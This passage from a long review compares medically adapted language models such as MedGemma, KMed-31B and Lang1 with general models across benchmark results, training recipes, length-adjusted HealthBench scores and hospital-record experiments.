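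Some of the gain depends on the tests resembling the training images. Google does not label the retinal, pathology or skin test out-of-distribution, its term for data that played no part in developing the model. MedGemma 4B had trained on 32.6 million pathology patches, but it scored only 32.8 out of 100 on weighted F1 when tested on a public pathology collection that was new to it. It reached 94.5 after Google fine-tuned it on that collection. The gains transferred better for chest X-rays, where MedGemma 4B beat its base model by 15.5 and 18.1 points on two collections from outside the training data.

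MedGemma 1.5 (2026) repeated the pattern. Google left the image encoder alone and trained the 4B language model further on CT and MRI scans, whole pathology slides, more chest X-rays and laboratory reports. It also trained extra teacher models on CT, MRI and pathology for the distillation step. Most of the improvements came where the new data was:

- Accuracy on MRI scans rose from 51.3% to 64.7%, and on CT scans from 58.2% to 61.1%. Both tests use balanced yes-or-no questions, so 50% is guessing.
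- Accuracy on the synthetic patient records rose from 67.6% to 89.6%, after Google included training questions from that set for the 4B model for the first time.
- Retinal grading improved from 64.9% to 76.8%.

Other scores fell, with PubMedQA dropping from 73.4% to 67.6% and SLAKE, a set of questions about radiology images, from 72.3 to 59.8. Sellergren and colleagues attribute the SLAKE drop to the wider range of skills in the same small model, and also doubt the quality of the test.

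The developers also compared MedGemma 1.5, which had gone through two rounds of medical training, with Qwen3-VL-4B, a general model of the same size that came out about half a year after Gemma 3. Qwen3-VL-4B scored higher on all six medical text exams, including MedQA (76.8% against 69.1%). MedGemma 1.5 scored higher on all seven image classification tests, including retinal grading (76.8% against 41.9%).

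### KMed-31B: a specialist for each kind of task

By late 2026, general models had also overtaken the larger MedGemma on text. Google's Gemma-4-31B scored 53.9% on MedXpertQA without a reasoning step, more than twice MedGemma 27B's 25.7%. Part of that rise may be due to contamination, because MedXpertQA has been public since 2025. NAVER used Gemma-4-31B as the base for KMed-31B (November 2026), which is meant for hospitals that cannot send patient data outside and must run the software on their own computers.

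NAVER's team sorted medical tasks by the feedback available for training. Exam questions and diagnoses had reference answers, and conversations had rubrics. The team trained a separate copy of the model, called a specialist, for each of four kinds of task.

The team trained three specialist models by answer matching. One answered MedQA questions without seeing the options, another answered multiple-choice questions from MedMCQA, and the third diagnosed about 13,000 published cases. Some case descriptions revealed the diagnosis, so the team had a language model rewrite them without the conclusions and confirmatory test results.

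In each training step the specialist writes 16 answers to the same question. A variant of group relative policy optimization (GRPO) then compares each answer's reward with those of the rest of its group:

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the other answers) / standard deviation of the others' rewards

If four of the 16 answers are right, a right answer has an advantage of about 2 and a wrong one about −0.6. If all 16 are right or all are wrong, there is nothing to compare, so the team drops the group. For a similar reason, it left out MedMCQA questions that the base model had answered correctly in all ten attempts or in none.

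The fourth specialist learned to hold conversations with patients and clinicians. NAVER used no real conversations for this. It had a language model play both sides of simulated consultations, with cases based on the Korean medical licensing examination. The simulated user often held back relevant facts, so a good reply had to ask for them. Training then ran in three stages:

1. In supervised fine-tuning, the specialist imitated 50,000 replies from Kimi-K3, a stronger model. NAVER had instructed Kimi-K3 to ask about missing information and to check whether the request rested on a mistake. HealthBench Hard rose by 7.55 points.
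2. In reinforcement learning with fixed rubrics, a grading model scored each reply against criteria that Kimi-K3 had written in advance for that conversation. This brought another 12.47 points.
3. In reinforcement learning with fresh rubrics, the grading model wrote new criteria during training, after comparing the specialist's current replies with replies from four other models. This brought 3.07 points.

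The specialist model scored 46.04 on HealthBench Hard after training, up from 22.95 for its base model, Gemma-4-31B. Gemma-4-31B also graded replies in the last two training stages, so it could already recognise better replies to some degree before it learned to write them. The training probably changed how the model answers more than it added medical knowledge.

### Merging the specialists

A hospital needs one model rather than four, so NAVER distilled the specialists into a single student that starts as a fresh copy of Gemma-4-31B. The student writes an answer, and the specialist for that kind of task scores every token in it. The score compares the specialist's probability for the token with the probability from the pretrained version of Gemma, before Google taught it to follow instructions:

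Δ(token) = log p_specialist(token) − log p_pretrained(token)

A token that is four times as likely under the specialist has a Δ of log 4, or about 1.39. The method subtracts the average Δ over the tokens the student could have generated at that point, and a positive result makes the chosen token more likely. It ignores this score when a direct comparison between specialist and student favors the opposite change. NAVER trained with this method for 100 steps, using 512 prompts per step.

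KMed has two versions, one that answers directly and one, called thinking, that first generates a chain of reasoning. The table compares each version with the base model in the same mode. HealthBench Professional consists of 525 conversations that physicians wrote while testing an assistant for clinicians. NEJM AI QA takes its questions from Israeli specialist board exams.

| Test | Gemma-4-31B | KMed-31B | Gemma-4-31B, thinking | KMed-31B, thinking |
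|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench Hard | 22.95 | 41.87 | 23.80 | 51.48 |
| HealthBench Professional | 37.92 | 50.20 | 41.97 | 59.18 |
| MedXpertQA, text only | 53.86 | 56.32 | 58.62 | 58.64 |
| JAMA cases | 75.89 | 76.06 | 78.02 | 77.86 |
| NEJM AI QA | 75.54 | 78.03 | 79.49 | 79.75 |
| MedQA | 93.08 | 94.38 | 94.41 | 94.38 |

Conversation scores rose sharply while exam scores barely changed, especially with thinking. KMed, the merged model, kept only part of the specialist's gain. Without thinking, it kept 82% on HealthBench Hard and 57% on HealthBench Professional.

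NAVER then repeated the recipe on Qwen3.8-27B, a general model from another family, in thinking mode. Its HealthBench Hard score rose from 35.64 to 50.14. The two models were almost 12 points apart on this test before training and within 1.5 points afterward. On MedXpertQA, Gemma's lead narrowed only from 14.7 points to about 12.4. With this recipe, the choice of base model made little difference to the conversation scores but still determined the exam scores.

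### Conversation scores against exam scores

NAVER trained separate specialists because it had found that training for one kind of task can worsen performance on another. Supervised training on consultations lowered the conversation specialist's scores by 5.61 points on MedXpertQA and 3.16 on the JAMA cases, even though the team had mixed exam questions into the data.

The team also trained one model on all four kinds of task together. This mixed model scored higher than the merged KMed on HealthBench Hard (43.57 against 41.87) and HealthBench Professional (58.25 against 50.20), but lower than plain Gemma on three of the four exams. Averaged over all six tests, the mixed and merged models are almost equal, at 65.93 and 66.14. The two are hard to compare directly because the mixed model started from the checkpoint that the consultation training had damaged, while the merged one started from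 plain Gemma. With Qwen3.8-27B, mixed training lowered the score on only one exam, by 0.9 points.

Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *ConRub-Med*, saw a similar pattern in one of two models. They used reinforcement learning with rubrics on 5,166 prompts, mostly medical. Three language models from different companies wrote criteria for each prompt, and the team kept only those that all three supported. The effect on conversation scores was large:

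| Test | Qwen3-4B | After training | Qwen3-32B | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench Hard | 6.30 | 38.98 | 9.46 | 33.17 |
| MedXpertQA, text only | 16.57 | 16.98 | 22.41 | 17.55 |
| MedMCQA | 57.52 | 59.12 | 69.04 | 68.59 |
| PubMedQA | 76.40 | 71.80 | 71.60 | 74.40 |

The 32B model lost almost five points on MedXpertQA, which has 2,450 questions, so sampling error alone is unlikely to explain the drop. But the 4B model lost nothing on that test, and PubMedQA scores moved in opposite directions in the two models. Zhu and colleagues trained each model only once, and their results suggest that scores can vary a great deal between runs. The last refinement to their method gave a new training signal to only 90 of 15,456 groups of answers, yet the 4B model scored 30 points higher on following instructions with the refinement than without it.

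NAVER also cites MeditronFO as evidence for the trade-off. In an earlier version of that study, adding synthetic patient cases to the training data made graders prefer the 70B model's open-ended answers but lowered its MedQA score by 1.33 points. In the revised version, Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues found no clear effect of those cases at 70B, but removing them reduced the preference for the 8B model's answers. Removing the public question sets lowered exam scores, and no other removal had a clearly significant effect on those scores.

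Their study does contain a more direct illustration, because Gemma-3-27B now has two medical versions. MedGemma, which learned mostly from exam questions, averages almost seven points more on the four exams than the MeditronFO version. The MeditronFO version did better on open-ended cases that clinicians wrote to provoke mistakes. Three language models judged the answers, and it won 57.1% of comparisons by majority vote, with ties counted as half, though one judge rated the two about equal. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues had also modelled some of their training cases on other cases from the same pool as the test cases, which may favour their version.

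Comparisons between medical models with different bases are much less informative about a trade-off. Baichuan, a Chinese AI company, reports 44.4 on HealthBench Hard for its 235-billion-parameter medical model in *Baichuan-M3* (2026). When NAVER tested that model on MedXpertQA, the model scored 38.74, against 58.62 for Gemma-4-31B. Without a test of Baichuan's own base model, the gap doesn't show whether medical training lowered the MedXpertQA score.

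The trade-off appeared in some training runs but is not a general rule. It was most evident when a team used supervised fine-tuning on consultations, and least evident when the merged model learned from separate specialists.

### Longer answers

A HealthBench reply earns points for each criterion it meets, so a longer reply has more chances to score. HealthBench Professional comes with a correction, and NAVER applied the same form to HealthBench Hard:

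adjusted score = score − c × (length in characters − 2,000)

For HealthBench Hard, NAVER set the length penalty at c = 0.0000784 per character on a scale from 0 to 1, which deducts almost four points out of 100 for every 500 characters above 2,000. With thinking off, the penalty lowered KMed's score from 41.87 to 25.25 and Gemma's from 22.95 to 18.50, so the gain from medical training shrank from 18.9 points to 6.75. These drops imply that KMed's replies averaged about 4,100 characters and Gemma's about 2,600. On HealthBench Professional, where the penalty is milder, the gain shrank from 12.3 points to 8.9.

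NAVER's main result is that KMed beats every other model it tested on HealthBench Hard, including proprietary ones. The length adjustment also changed this ranking. In non-thinking mode, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol scored 41.21 after the adjustment and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 31.97, both ahead of KMed. It isn't obvious which length penalty is right, since patients need some of the extra content, but a clinician with little time would care about the difference.

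All six MeditronFO models scored higher than their base models on raw HealthBench scores. With the milder penalty, Apertus-70B's gain fell from 9.9 points to 4.6, and the MeditronFO versions of EuroLLM-22B and Gemma-3-27B scored significantly below their base models.

NAVER's experiments show that rubric training can easily make replies longer. In one version, the grading model scored each criterion separately and added up the points. In another, it read the whole rubric and gave a single overall score. Adding up points led to a higher raw score on HealthBench Hard, 56.19 against 50.50, but replies became about twice as long and the adjusted score was much lower, 3.82 against 31.94. NAVER chose the single overall score for KMed.

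Longer replies can also contain more errors. *Baichuan-M3* reports that once Baichuan's earlier model met the common criteria, it added rarer clinical details to earn the remaining points, which raised the risk of false statements. For the new model, the team added a second check, in which one program splits each reply into single factual claims and another searches medical sources and marks each claim as supported, refuted or uncertain. Searching for every claim would be too slow, so the system reuses verdicts for claims with similar wording. The team acknowledges that this can confuse claims that differ only slightly in dosage.

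Zhu and colleagues instead changed the scoring rule to penalize errors. A correct statement on a criterion earns +1, an omission 0 and a wrong statement −1, whereas ordinary yes-or-no scoring treats omissions and errors alike. This raised the 4B model's HealthBench Hard score from 32.71 to 36.40 and shortened its replies. Yet the rule gives the same average to two medically very different replies, one with two correct points and one error, the other with one correct point and two omissions.

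### What the tests have in common with the training

In both rubric training and HealthBench, a language model checks replies against a list of criteria. Training a model to satisfy rubrics can therefore raise its HealthBench score even if developers copy no test questions, just as training on answer matching carries over to exams. Zhu and colleagues found no overlap between their prompts and HealthBench Hard.

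KMed improved most in the behaviour NAVER trained it for. On HealthBench Hard without thinking, its score for taking the user's context into account rose from 8.95 to 36.22, and its completeness score rose from 21.41 to 45.79. Accuracy rose by only nine points, from 34.90 to 43.98, and communication quality fell by three points. Asking a patient for missing facts is valuable in real consultations, so the improvement is useful beyond the benchmark. But most of the headline gain of 19 points is not a gain in medical accuracy.

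Some of this behaviour may not need training. NAVER had given Kimi-K3 instructions about missing information and mistaken requests, and it tested them on all four models that supplied its reference replies. All four scored higher on HealthBench Professional with the instructions, even after the length adjustment. But in the main comparison each model received only the conversation. A hospital could add the same instructions to Gemma's prompt, and the published comparison doesn't show how much of KMed's lead would remain.

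Developers also choose which models and tests to include. NAVER took its length penalty for HealthBench Hard from OpenAI's October 2026 documentation for GPT-6, but compared KMed with the older GPT-5.6-sol. It graded HealthBench replies with GPT-5-mini, not the grader OpenAI originally used, so its scores are not directly comparable with published ones. Baichuan's claim to outperform GPT-5.2 rests partly on two tests it created itself. NAVER and Google do report unfavorable results for their own models, including the adjusted scores and the losses on general exams, and NAVER notes that it trained most configurations only once. Neither company tested its model in real patient care.

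## Surveys of many models and the weight of the base model

Training experiments like Google's and NAVER's measure the effect of one training recipe on one base model, but hospitals choose among models that differ in size and age as well as medical training. Several research teams have run dozens of these models through the same tests, and the results give an idea of how much of the difference between models comes from the base model and how much from adaptation.

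### Med-PaLM 2 and GPT-4

The comparison between medical fine-tuning and base-model quality first drew wide attention in 2023. Med-PaLM 2, a version of Google's general model PaLM 2 tuned for medicine, was among the strongest models on medical exam questions. Later that year, Microsoft researchers tested GPT-4 on such questions with Medprompt, a method that changes only the prompting.

*Toward trustworthy diagnostic AI* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the three parts of Medprompt. For each question, the method selects suitable worked examples, and GPT-4 generates the reasoning that goes with them. GPT-4 then answers the question several times, and the method combines the answers. The options appear in a different order each time because language models tend to favour certain option letters whatever the options contain. With Medprompt, GPT-4 matched or beat the specially tuned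 models on standard medical benchmarks.

The two models were built on different base models, so the result left open whether medical tuning would have improved GPT-4 too. Medprompt also used medical data, because its worked examples are medical questions with answers. But the result showed that a strong general model with a careful prompt could do well on medical exams without medical tuning. Yuan and colleagues cite a later study by Ray and colleagues that reached much the same conclusion about clinical question answering.

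Exam questions have since become a poor way to tell good models apart. *Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support* (Cardenal-Antolin, Fellay and colleagues, 2026) reports that the accuracy of language models on US licensing questions rose from 38.1% in 2021 to 95.8% in 2025. Gemma-4-31B, which anyone can download, scored 93% on MedQA in NAVER's tests before any medical adaptation. Many newer surveys therefore use harder or more realistic material.

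### One worked example

*Evaluating Multi-Turn Multimodal Diagnostic Reasoning on Challenging Real-World Clinical Cases* (Yang, Xuan and colleagues, 2026) introduces ClinMM-Bench, a test built from 1,089 published case reports with 3,760 images. The model receives each case in about five stages and revises its diagnosis as it goes. Two language models each grade the diagnosis as wrong (0), partly right (1) or completely right (2), and the score is the average of the two grades.

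The 15 models in the study include Google's general Gemma 3 and the medical MedGemma at two sizes, which allows a small calculation:

| Size | Gemma 3 | MedGemma | Effect of adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | 0.435 | 0.485 | +0.050 |
| 27 billion parameters | 0.591 | 0.606 | +0.015 |
| Effect of size | +0.156 | +0.121 | |

The total gain from Gemma 3 4B to MedGemma 27B is 0.171. Increasing size first adds 0.156, and medical adaptation then adds 0.015. Adapting first adds 0.050, and increasing size then adds 0.121. Averaged over the two orders, size accounts for about 81% of the gain and adaptation for about 19%.

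GPT-5 scored 1.140 at its medium reasoning setting, 0.534 above MedGemma 27B. Moving to a leading general model thus raised the score about three times as much as size and adaptation together. OpenAI doesn't publish GPT-5's size or training data, so outsiders can't break that gap down much further. They can isolate the effect of reasoning effort, because the same model scored 1.031 at its minimal setting.

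The two graders, GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, were also among the models tested. A grader may give higher scores to answers that resemble its own. But Gemini 3 Pro, which was not a grader, scored 1.038, so this bias is unlikely to explain most of the gap.

The 0.015 that adaptation added at 27B amounts to about 16 points over 1,089 cases, equivalent to 16 wrong diagnoses becoming partly right. Gemma 27B got 5.8% of diagnoses completely right, MedGemma 27B 6.6% and GPT-5 33.9%. Medical training did improve the reasoning in one respect, as the share of MedGemma's statements with no support in the reference reasoning was lower than Gemma's by 0.064 at 4B and 0.020 at 27B.

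The generation of the base model also mattered. The newer Qwen3-VL-4B, also a general model, scored 0.551. Its 0.116 lead over Gemma 3 at the same size was more than twice the gain from medical adaptation.

### The same subtraction on other tests

Two other surveys include the same four Google models. *Medmarks* ranks 61 models on 30 open benchmarks by mean win rate, a measure of how often a model does better than the others. *MedLoCoMo* (2026) tests memory over long patient histories. It uses simulated doctor-patient conversations based on the records of 100 patients in MIMIC-IV, with an average of about 30 hospital admissions and 74,500 tokens per patient. The score combines correct answers and correct refusals, because some questions have no answer in the record.

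The table sets these results beside ClinMM-Bench and beside the exam scores that Google reported for its own models.

| Test | Gemma 3, from 4B to 27B | Medical adaptation at 4B | Medical adaptation at 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ClinMM-Bench (0 to 2) | +0.156 | +0.050 | +0.015 |
| Medmarks (win rate, 0 to 1) | +0.140 | +0.057 | +0.041 |
| MedLoCoMo (percent) | +27.7 | +5.8 | −2.1 |
| MedQA (percent) | +24.2 | +13.7 | +12.8 |
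| MedXpertQA, text only (percent) | +4.1 | +2.6 | +10.0 |

Increasing model size raised scores more than medical adaptation did on every test except MedXpertQA, where adapting the 27B model raised the score more than twice as much as increasing size did. Adaptation also usually helped the larger model less, though Google trained and tested the two MedGemma models differently, which makes the comparison less clear.

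MedGemma 27B lost to Gemma on MedLoCoMo because it answered fewer of the answerable questions correctly (25.1% against 33.9%), although it declined unanswerable ones more reliably (64.6% against 53.0%). Both scored well below Qwen3.5-4B, a newer general model about a seventh of their size, which reached 48.8 on the combined score. Input length may explain part of that gap, because the longest patient history has 156,528 tokens, which is within Qwen3.5's limit of 256,000 but over Gemma 3's limit of 128,000.

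Medmarks offers the best survey evidence in favour of medical adaptation. MedGemma beat Gemma at both sizes, but the other pairs are less convincing. The paper's text reports a win rate of 0.552 for AntAngelMed, a medical model with 100 billion parameters, against 0.517 for its base model, Ling Flash 2.0. One of its tables lists 0.489 and 0.487 instead, which is practically a tie. Baichuan-M3 scored just below its base model on questions with checkable answers (0.598 against 0.603) but clearly above it on open-ended ones (0.568 against 0.516). Conversation training had a similar effect in NAVER's experiments.

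Medmarks also shows how quickly a new generation of general models can overtake an adapted model. The reasoning version of Qwen3-4B had a win rate of 0.483, compared with 0.378 for MedGemma 4B and 0.502 for MedGemma 27B. *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar result. MedGemma-4B improved on its base model by about 17%, and another medical model, BioMed-R1-8B, improved on its base model by about 20%, but Qwen3-8B, which had no medical tuning, had the highest average in the study.

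### Whether the gain shrinks as base models grow

The Gemma results and some of the matched comparisons suggest that adaptation matters less for larger models. In those comparisons, Jeong and colleagues saw smaller benefits for newer base models after task training. Experiments that apply one recipe to models of many sizes are a better test, and they don't show the benefit declining steadily with size.

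Doll, Schulze Buschhoff and colleagues (2026) published the newest of these studies, *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?* They continued the pretraining of eight general Qwen models, with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, on 9.5 billion tokens of German medical web text, then merged each result with the original model's weights to preserve its ability to follow instructions. They measured how much of the gap between each original model and the next larger general model the adapted version closed, and found that the larger adapted models closed more of it.

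A larger share of the gap isn't necessarily a larger gain, since the gap between neighbouring sizes may be smaller at the top of the range. On exam questions, the largest Qwen2.5 model (7B) and the smallest Qwen3 model (0.6B) had the strongest relative gains in their families. Only these two improved on a German version of HealthBench with 180 conversations. The gain in answer quality per unit of computing fell about tenfold from the smallest models to the largest.

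Doll and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment by Malaquias Junior and colleagues, who continued the pretraining of Qwen2.5 models from 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on Portuguese legal, medical and accounting text. The specialized models did better than the general ones at every size for the same computing budget, and the advantage grew with size, although the researchers had expected larger models to benefit less. They measured perplexity on multiple-choice questions, which reflects how much probability a model gives to the right text, not how useful its answers are.

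Adaptation may help more in German and Portuguese, because general models have seen less medical text in those languages than in English. *Can Continual Pre-training Bridge the Performance Gap* (2026) reports another success in German. After continued pretraining and merging, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model won about 3.5 times as many comparisons against the general Mistral-Small-24B as it had before. But it also mixed languages and became more verbose.

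These experiments don't support a rule that adaptation helps less as models get larger. The gain seems to depend more on what the base model lacks, and larger and newer models have fewer gaps in English medical knowledge.

### Clinical text in nine languages

*BRIDGE* (Wu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest survey of how models handle clinical text. It covers 87 tasks in nine languages, drawn from 59 datasets of mostly hospital notes and case reports, with some online consultations. The tasks include finding diseases and drugs in a note, predicting outcomes, summarising and assigning billing codes. The team tested 95 models in three ways: with no examples, with instructions to reason step by step, and with five examples. A model's overall score, from 0 to 100, is its average over all tasks.

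Without examples, the highest score was 44.8, for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. DeepSeek-R1, a general model that scores about 92 on US licensing questions, reached 44.2. The comparisons between medical and general models were mostly unfavourable to the medical ones:

| Medical model | Score | General model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-27B | 40.8 | Gemma-3-27B | 39.9 |
| HuatuoGPT-o1-72B | 41.0 | Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 41.6 |
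| Llama-3.1-8B-UltraMedical | 20.2 | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 29.0 |
| Llama-3-70B-UltraMedical | 33.4 | Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 39.1 |

MedGemma's lead is not significant (p = 0.12). The last row compares a medical version of Llama 3 with a general model from the next release, so the difference reflects both adaptation and a newer base. The models in the third row are more closely matched, and there the adapted model scored almost nine points lower. The 70B version of Llama 3.1 scored ten points higher than the 8B version.

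Llama 4 Scout scored 35.1, below the older and smaller Llama 3.3 70B at 39.9, so size and release date are only rough guides to the quality of a base model.

With five examples in the prompt, 91 of the 95 models improved. MedGemma-27B rose to 52.0, behind only GPT-4o (52.6) and three versions of Gemini. This was the best result by a medical model in BRIDGE, and it matters for hospitals that can supply examples.

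### National exams, HIV care and medical errors

Larger models scored much higher on Italian medical exams. In *Generalist large language models in a specialized world*, Buonocore, Russo and colleagues (2026) tested 37 models on almost 11,000 unpublished questions from the exams for entering medical school, obtaining a licence and starting specialist training. Average accuracy was 12.8% for models with up to 1 billion parameters, 47.3% for those with 5 to 10 billion, and 86.8% for those with 50 to 100 billion. Accuracy levelled off above that size. The smallest models scored below the 20% expected from guessing because many of their replies did not contain a valid option.

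Llama 3.1 answered 604 of the 966 specialist-training questions correctly at 8 billion parameters and 912 at 405 billion. Buonocore and colleagues also compared the 8B model with three medical versions of Llama and found no evidence that specialization helped. Their paper names the base model as Llama 3 in one place and Llama 3.1 in another, so the medical versions may not exactly match the base model they were compared with.

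The HIV study by Cardenal-Antolin and colleagues is smaller but includes open-ended clinical questions. The team wrote or adapted 63 questions, from "How is HIV diagnosed?" to long patient cases, some with misleading hints added. Ten models answered each question five times, and GPT-4o graded the answers from 0 to 5 against clinician-approved reference answers. The table shows seven of the ten models.

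| Model | Medical | Comprehension | Reasoning | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | no | 4.12 | 4.03 | 4.49 |
| MedGemma-27B | yes | 3.96 | 3.87 | 4.38 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | no | 3.89 | 3.68 | 4.21 |
| Gemma-3-27B | no | 3.63 | 3.51 | 3.94 |
| Meditron-3-70B | yes | 3.63 | 3.40 | 3.90 |
| Med42-v2-70B | yes | 3.61 | 3.45 | 3.90 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | no | 3.42 | 3.17 | 3.66 |

The two 70B medical models did worse than the general Llama of the same size, but they were built on older versions of Llama. In the only closely matched pair, the medical model did better. MedGemma scored 0.36 points higher than Gemma on reasoning, about 70% of the difference between the 8B and 70B Llama models, and it beat every 70B model in the study.

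This is a notable success for adaptation, with two reservations. Of the 63 questions, 52 come from US licensing exams, the kind of material that makes up most of MedGemma's training. The team warns that models may have seen such questions before. Also, four clinicians checked the grading, but on only nine answers.

Medical models did less well at finding mistakes. For *MedErrBench*, published in the Findings of the ACL 2026 conference, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) inserted errors such as a wrong diagnosis or drug into exam cases in English, Chinese and Arabic, and asked models to detect, locate and correct them. The Chinese technology news site 雷峰网 (Leiphone), in *通用模型竟然比医疗专用模型更懂医疗？*, presented the study as proof that general models beat medical ones at medicine.

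The best performers were mostly Doubao and DeepSeek, two Chinese model families that Ma and colleagues classify as language-specialized, not general. In English, the models they call general detected 51% to 66% of errors correctly and the medical ones 51% to 57%, so the two groups overlap. Ma and colleagues didn't test plain Gemma 3, so their results can't show how MedGemma compares with its base model.

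The data include one matched pair, HuatuoGPT-o1-7B and its base model, Qwen2.5-7B. The fine-tuned model's detection accuracy was about the same as the base model's in English (57.4% against 56.3%), but lower in Chinese (52.5% against 62.5%) and Arabic (37.1% against 53.6%). These test sets are small. The Chinese scores are all multiples of half a percentage point, which suggests 200 cases, so the ten-point gap in Chinese is only borderline evidence of a difference.

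### Possible reasons

General models may already contain much of the knowledge that medical training supplies. In the HIV study, knowledge was the strongest of the three skills in the table for all seven models, medical or not. *MedMeta* (2026) tests this more directly by having models write the conclusions of meta-analyses, which pool the results of earlier studies. When the models worked from memory, language-model graders rated MedGemma's conclusions 0.403 points higher than Gemma's, a significant difference. When retrieval supplied the source material, neither the expert graders nor the language-model graders found a significant difference.

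Medical training may mainly improve recall, which retrieval or a larger base model can also improve. Buskila (2026), in *Domain Fine-Tuning vs. Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medical Multiple-Choice Question Answering*, got a different result with 4-billion-parameter models. MedGemma scored 53.3%, 6.8 points above Gemma, and adding retrieved passages to the prompt did not significantly help either model. The passages were explanations from MedMCQA, a narrower source than a clinician would consult, and a small model may also use them poorly.

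The effect of general reasoning is less clear. Models with a reasoning step usually did better in Medmarks, and GPT-5 improved with more reasoning effort on ClinMM-Bench. But the reasoning versions of Qwen3-VL scored lower than the ordinary versions on the same benchmark, with 0.657 against 0.718 at 32 billion parameters. In BRIDGE, asking models to reason step by step helped only 11 of 95.

The evidence is strongest for instruction following. Several medical models in BRIDGE often failed to give a valid response, and some scored much higher when given examples of the expected format. With five examples, OpenBioLLM-8B rose from 14.2 to 33.1 and Meditron-70B from 15.7 to 32.1. Med42 left several HIV questions unanswered. The Medmarks team noticed that smaller and medical models ignored formatting instructions more often, so it wrote a more tolerant grading program. That may be one reason medical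 models look better in Medmarks than in BRIDGE.

Wu and colleagues also point to the shortage of patient records in the training data. Doll and colleagues warn about how adaptation is judged, because in their experiment helpfulness, clarity and engagement levelled off early in training, while factual accuracy kept improving until the end. A model can therefore sound medically knowledgeable before its knowledge has improved much. Models reached 90% of their gain in preference ratings after a median of 1.7 billion tokens, compared with 3.5 billion for exam accuracy, though this difference fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.06).

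### Differences that surveys cannot separate

A survey can rank the models that a hospital might install, but it usually can't show why one model scores higher than another. In the Italian study, nine of the ten medical models have 8 billion parameters or fewer, so comparing the average scores of medical and general models would mostly reflect size. Statistical adjustment can't reliably separate the effects of medical fine-tuning and small size when the two nearly always occur together. In BRIDGE, many medical models also start from older base models, so a low score may reflect the base model's age.

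Cardenal-Antolin and colleagues write that because their models differ in generation, training scale and overall ability, the findings "cannot be interpreted as evidence that medical fine-tuning is ineffective". They recommend comparing models within one family, such as Gemma and MedGemma. Yet they later call current medical fine-tuning strategies insufficient, a claim that goes beyond what their data can support and fits poorly with MedGemma's clear gain.

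The benchmarks also differ in their risk of contamination. The Italian questions were unpublished, and Wu and colleagues found little sign of the BRIDGE tasks in the models' training data, but ClinMM-Bench draws on open articles in PubMed Central, a common source of pretraining text. Larger models tend to memorize more of their training text, so some of the apparent benefit of size on ClinMM-Bench could come from memorized published cases.

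Survey results also depend on the choice of prompts. Buonocore and colleagues used one plain prompt for all 37 models, and the HIV team used one set of instructions for all ten, so some of the differences between models may reflect prompt format, as in the matched comparisons.

Surveys cover only the models researchers can access, and a newer model could change the rankings within months. The Italian study stopped at models from August 2024, and BRIDGE could not include Med-PaLM 2. The commercial assistants that clinicians use are largely missing from these surveys.

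## Experiments with hospital records

The medical models in the surveys and matched comparisons had learned mostly from journal articles, exam questions and conversations. Hospitals also have data that the web lacks, including millions of clinical notes and records of what happened to patients afterwards, such as whether they died or came back within a month. A developer can use the notes alone for pretraining, or pair them with outcomes to make labelled examples for supervised fine-tuning. Researchers at NYU Langone Health, a hospital system in New York, have tested how much each kind of data adds, and their results are the strongest evidence for specialised models.

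### NYUTron

By 2023 general models handled clinical text well enough for researchers to ask whether hospitals still needed their own models. *Do We Still Need Clinical Language Models?* (2023) reported that they did. Clinical models with only 345 million parameters beat general models given examples in the prompt, even when the clinical models had few labelled examples to train on.

Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2023) described NYUTron, a BERT-style model with 109 million parameters, in *Health system-scale language models are all-purpose prediction engines*. They pretrained it on 7.25 million notes from 387,144 NYU Langone patients, then fine-tuned a separate copy for each of five prediction tasks.

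The team studied readmission within 30 days most closely. NYUTron needed about 10,000 labelled discharge notes to reach an AUROC of about 75%, while the same kind of model with random starting weights needed about 100,000. Models trained on web and biomedical text instead of notes did about as badly as the one with random starting weights. With the full set of almost 400,000 labels, NYUTron led those models by only 2.4 to 3.2 points.

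With all the labels, pretraining on notes from another hospital worked about as well. A model whose pretraining included notes from the University of Florida scored 80.1%, against 79.9% for NYUTron. NYUTron did better only when labels were scarce.

From January to April 2022, NYUTron ran in the live record system and scored each discharge note when a doctor signed it. Of 29,286 discharges, 3,271 led to a readmission, and NYUTron flagged 82.3% of these. About one in five of its flags was correct, which means it flagged roughly 13,000 discharges, or 45% of the total. The trial did not test any intervention based on the predictions, so it measured accuracy and not benefit to patients.

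### How the team built Lang1

*Generalist Foundation Models Are Not Clinical Enough for Hospital Operations* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares Lang1, the successor to NYUTron, with much larger general models. Lang1 has versions with 100 million, 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. Most medical models start from a general base model, but the team pretrained Lang1 from scratch on 80 billion tokens of NYU Langone notes and 627 billion tokens of web text (the SlimPajama corpus). The notes cover 11.7 million patients from 2003 to 2023 and include pathology and radiology reports.

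Notes make up about 11% of that mixture, but the team drew equally from both sources during training. The 1B model trained on 314.5 billion tokens, enough to cover the notes about twice and about a quarter of the web text once. This took about 30 days on 64 GPUs and would cost about $180,000 at cloud prices.

The team then fine-tuned the models on labelled notes for five tasks, which together form a test suite called ReMedE.

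| Task | Note given to the model | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Readmission | Discharge note | Return to hospital within 30 days (about 11% of cases) |
| Death in hospital | Admission note | Death before discharge (just under 2%) |
| Length of stay | Admission note | 0–2, 3, 4–5 or more than 5 days |
| Comorbidity | Admission note | One of five bands of the Charlson index, a score for chronic illness |
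| Insurance denial | Admission note | Whether the insurer rejects the claim (12–14%) |

Each note becomes a multiple-choice question, and fine-tuning teaches the model to pick the right option. To get a risk score, the team takes the number z that the model assigns to each option and converts these numbers into probabilities:

p(option k) = exp(z_k) / Σⱼ exp(z_j)

For tasks with more than two options, the team calculates the AUROC for each option against all the others.

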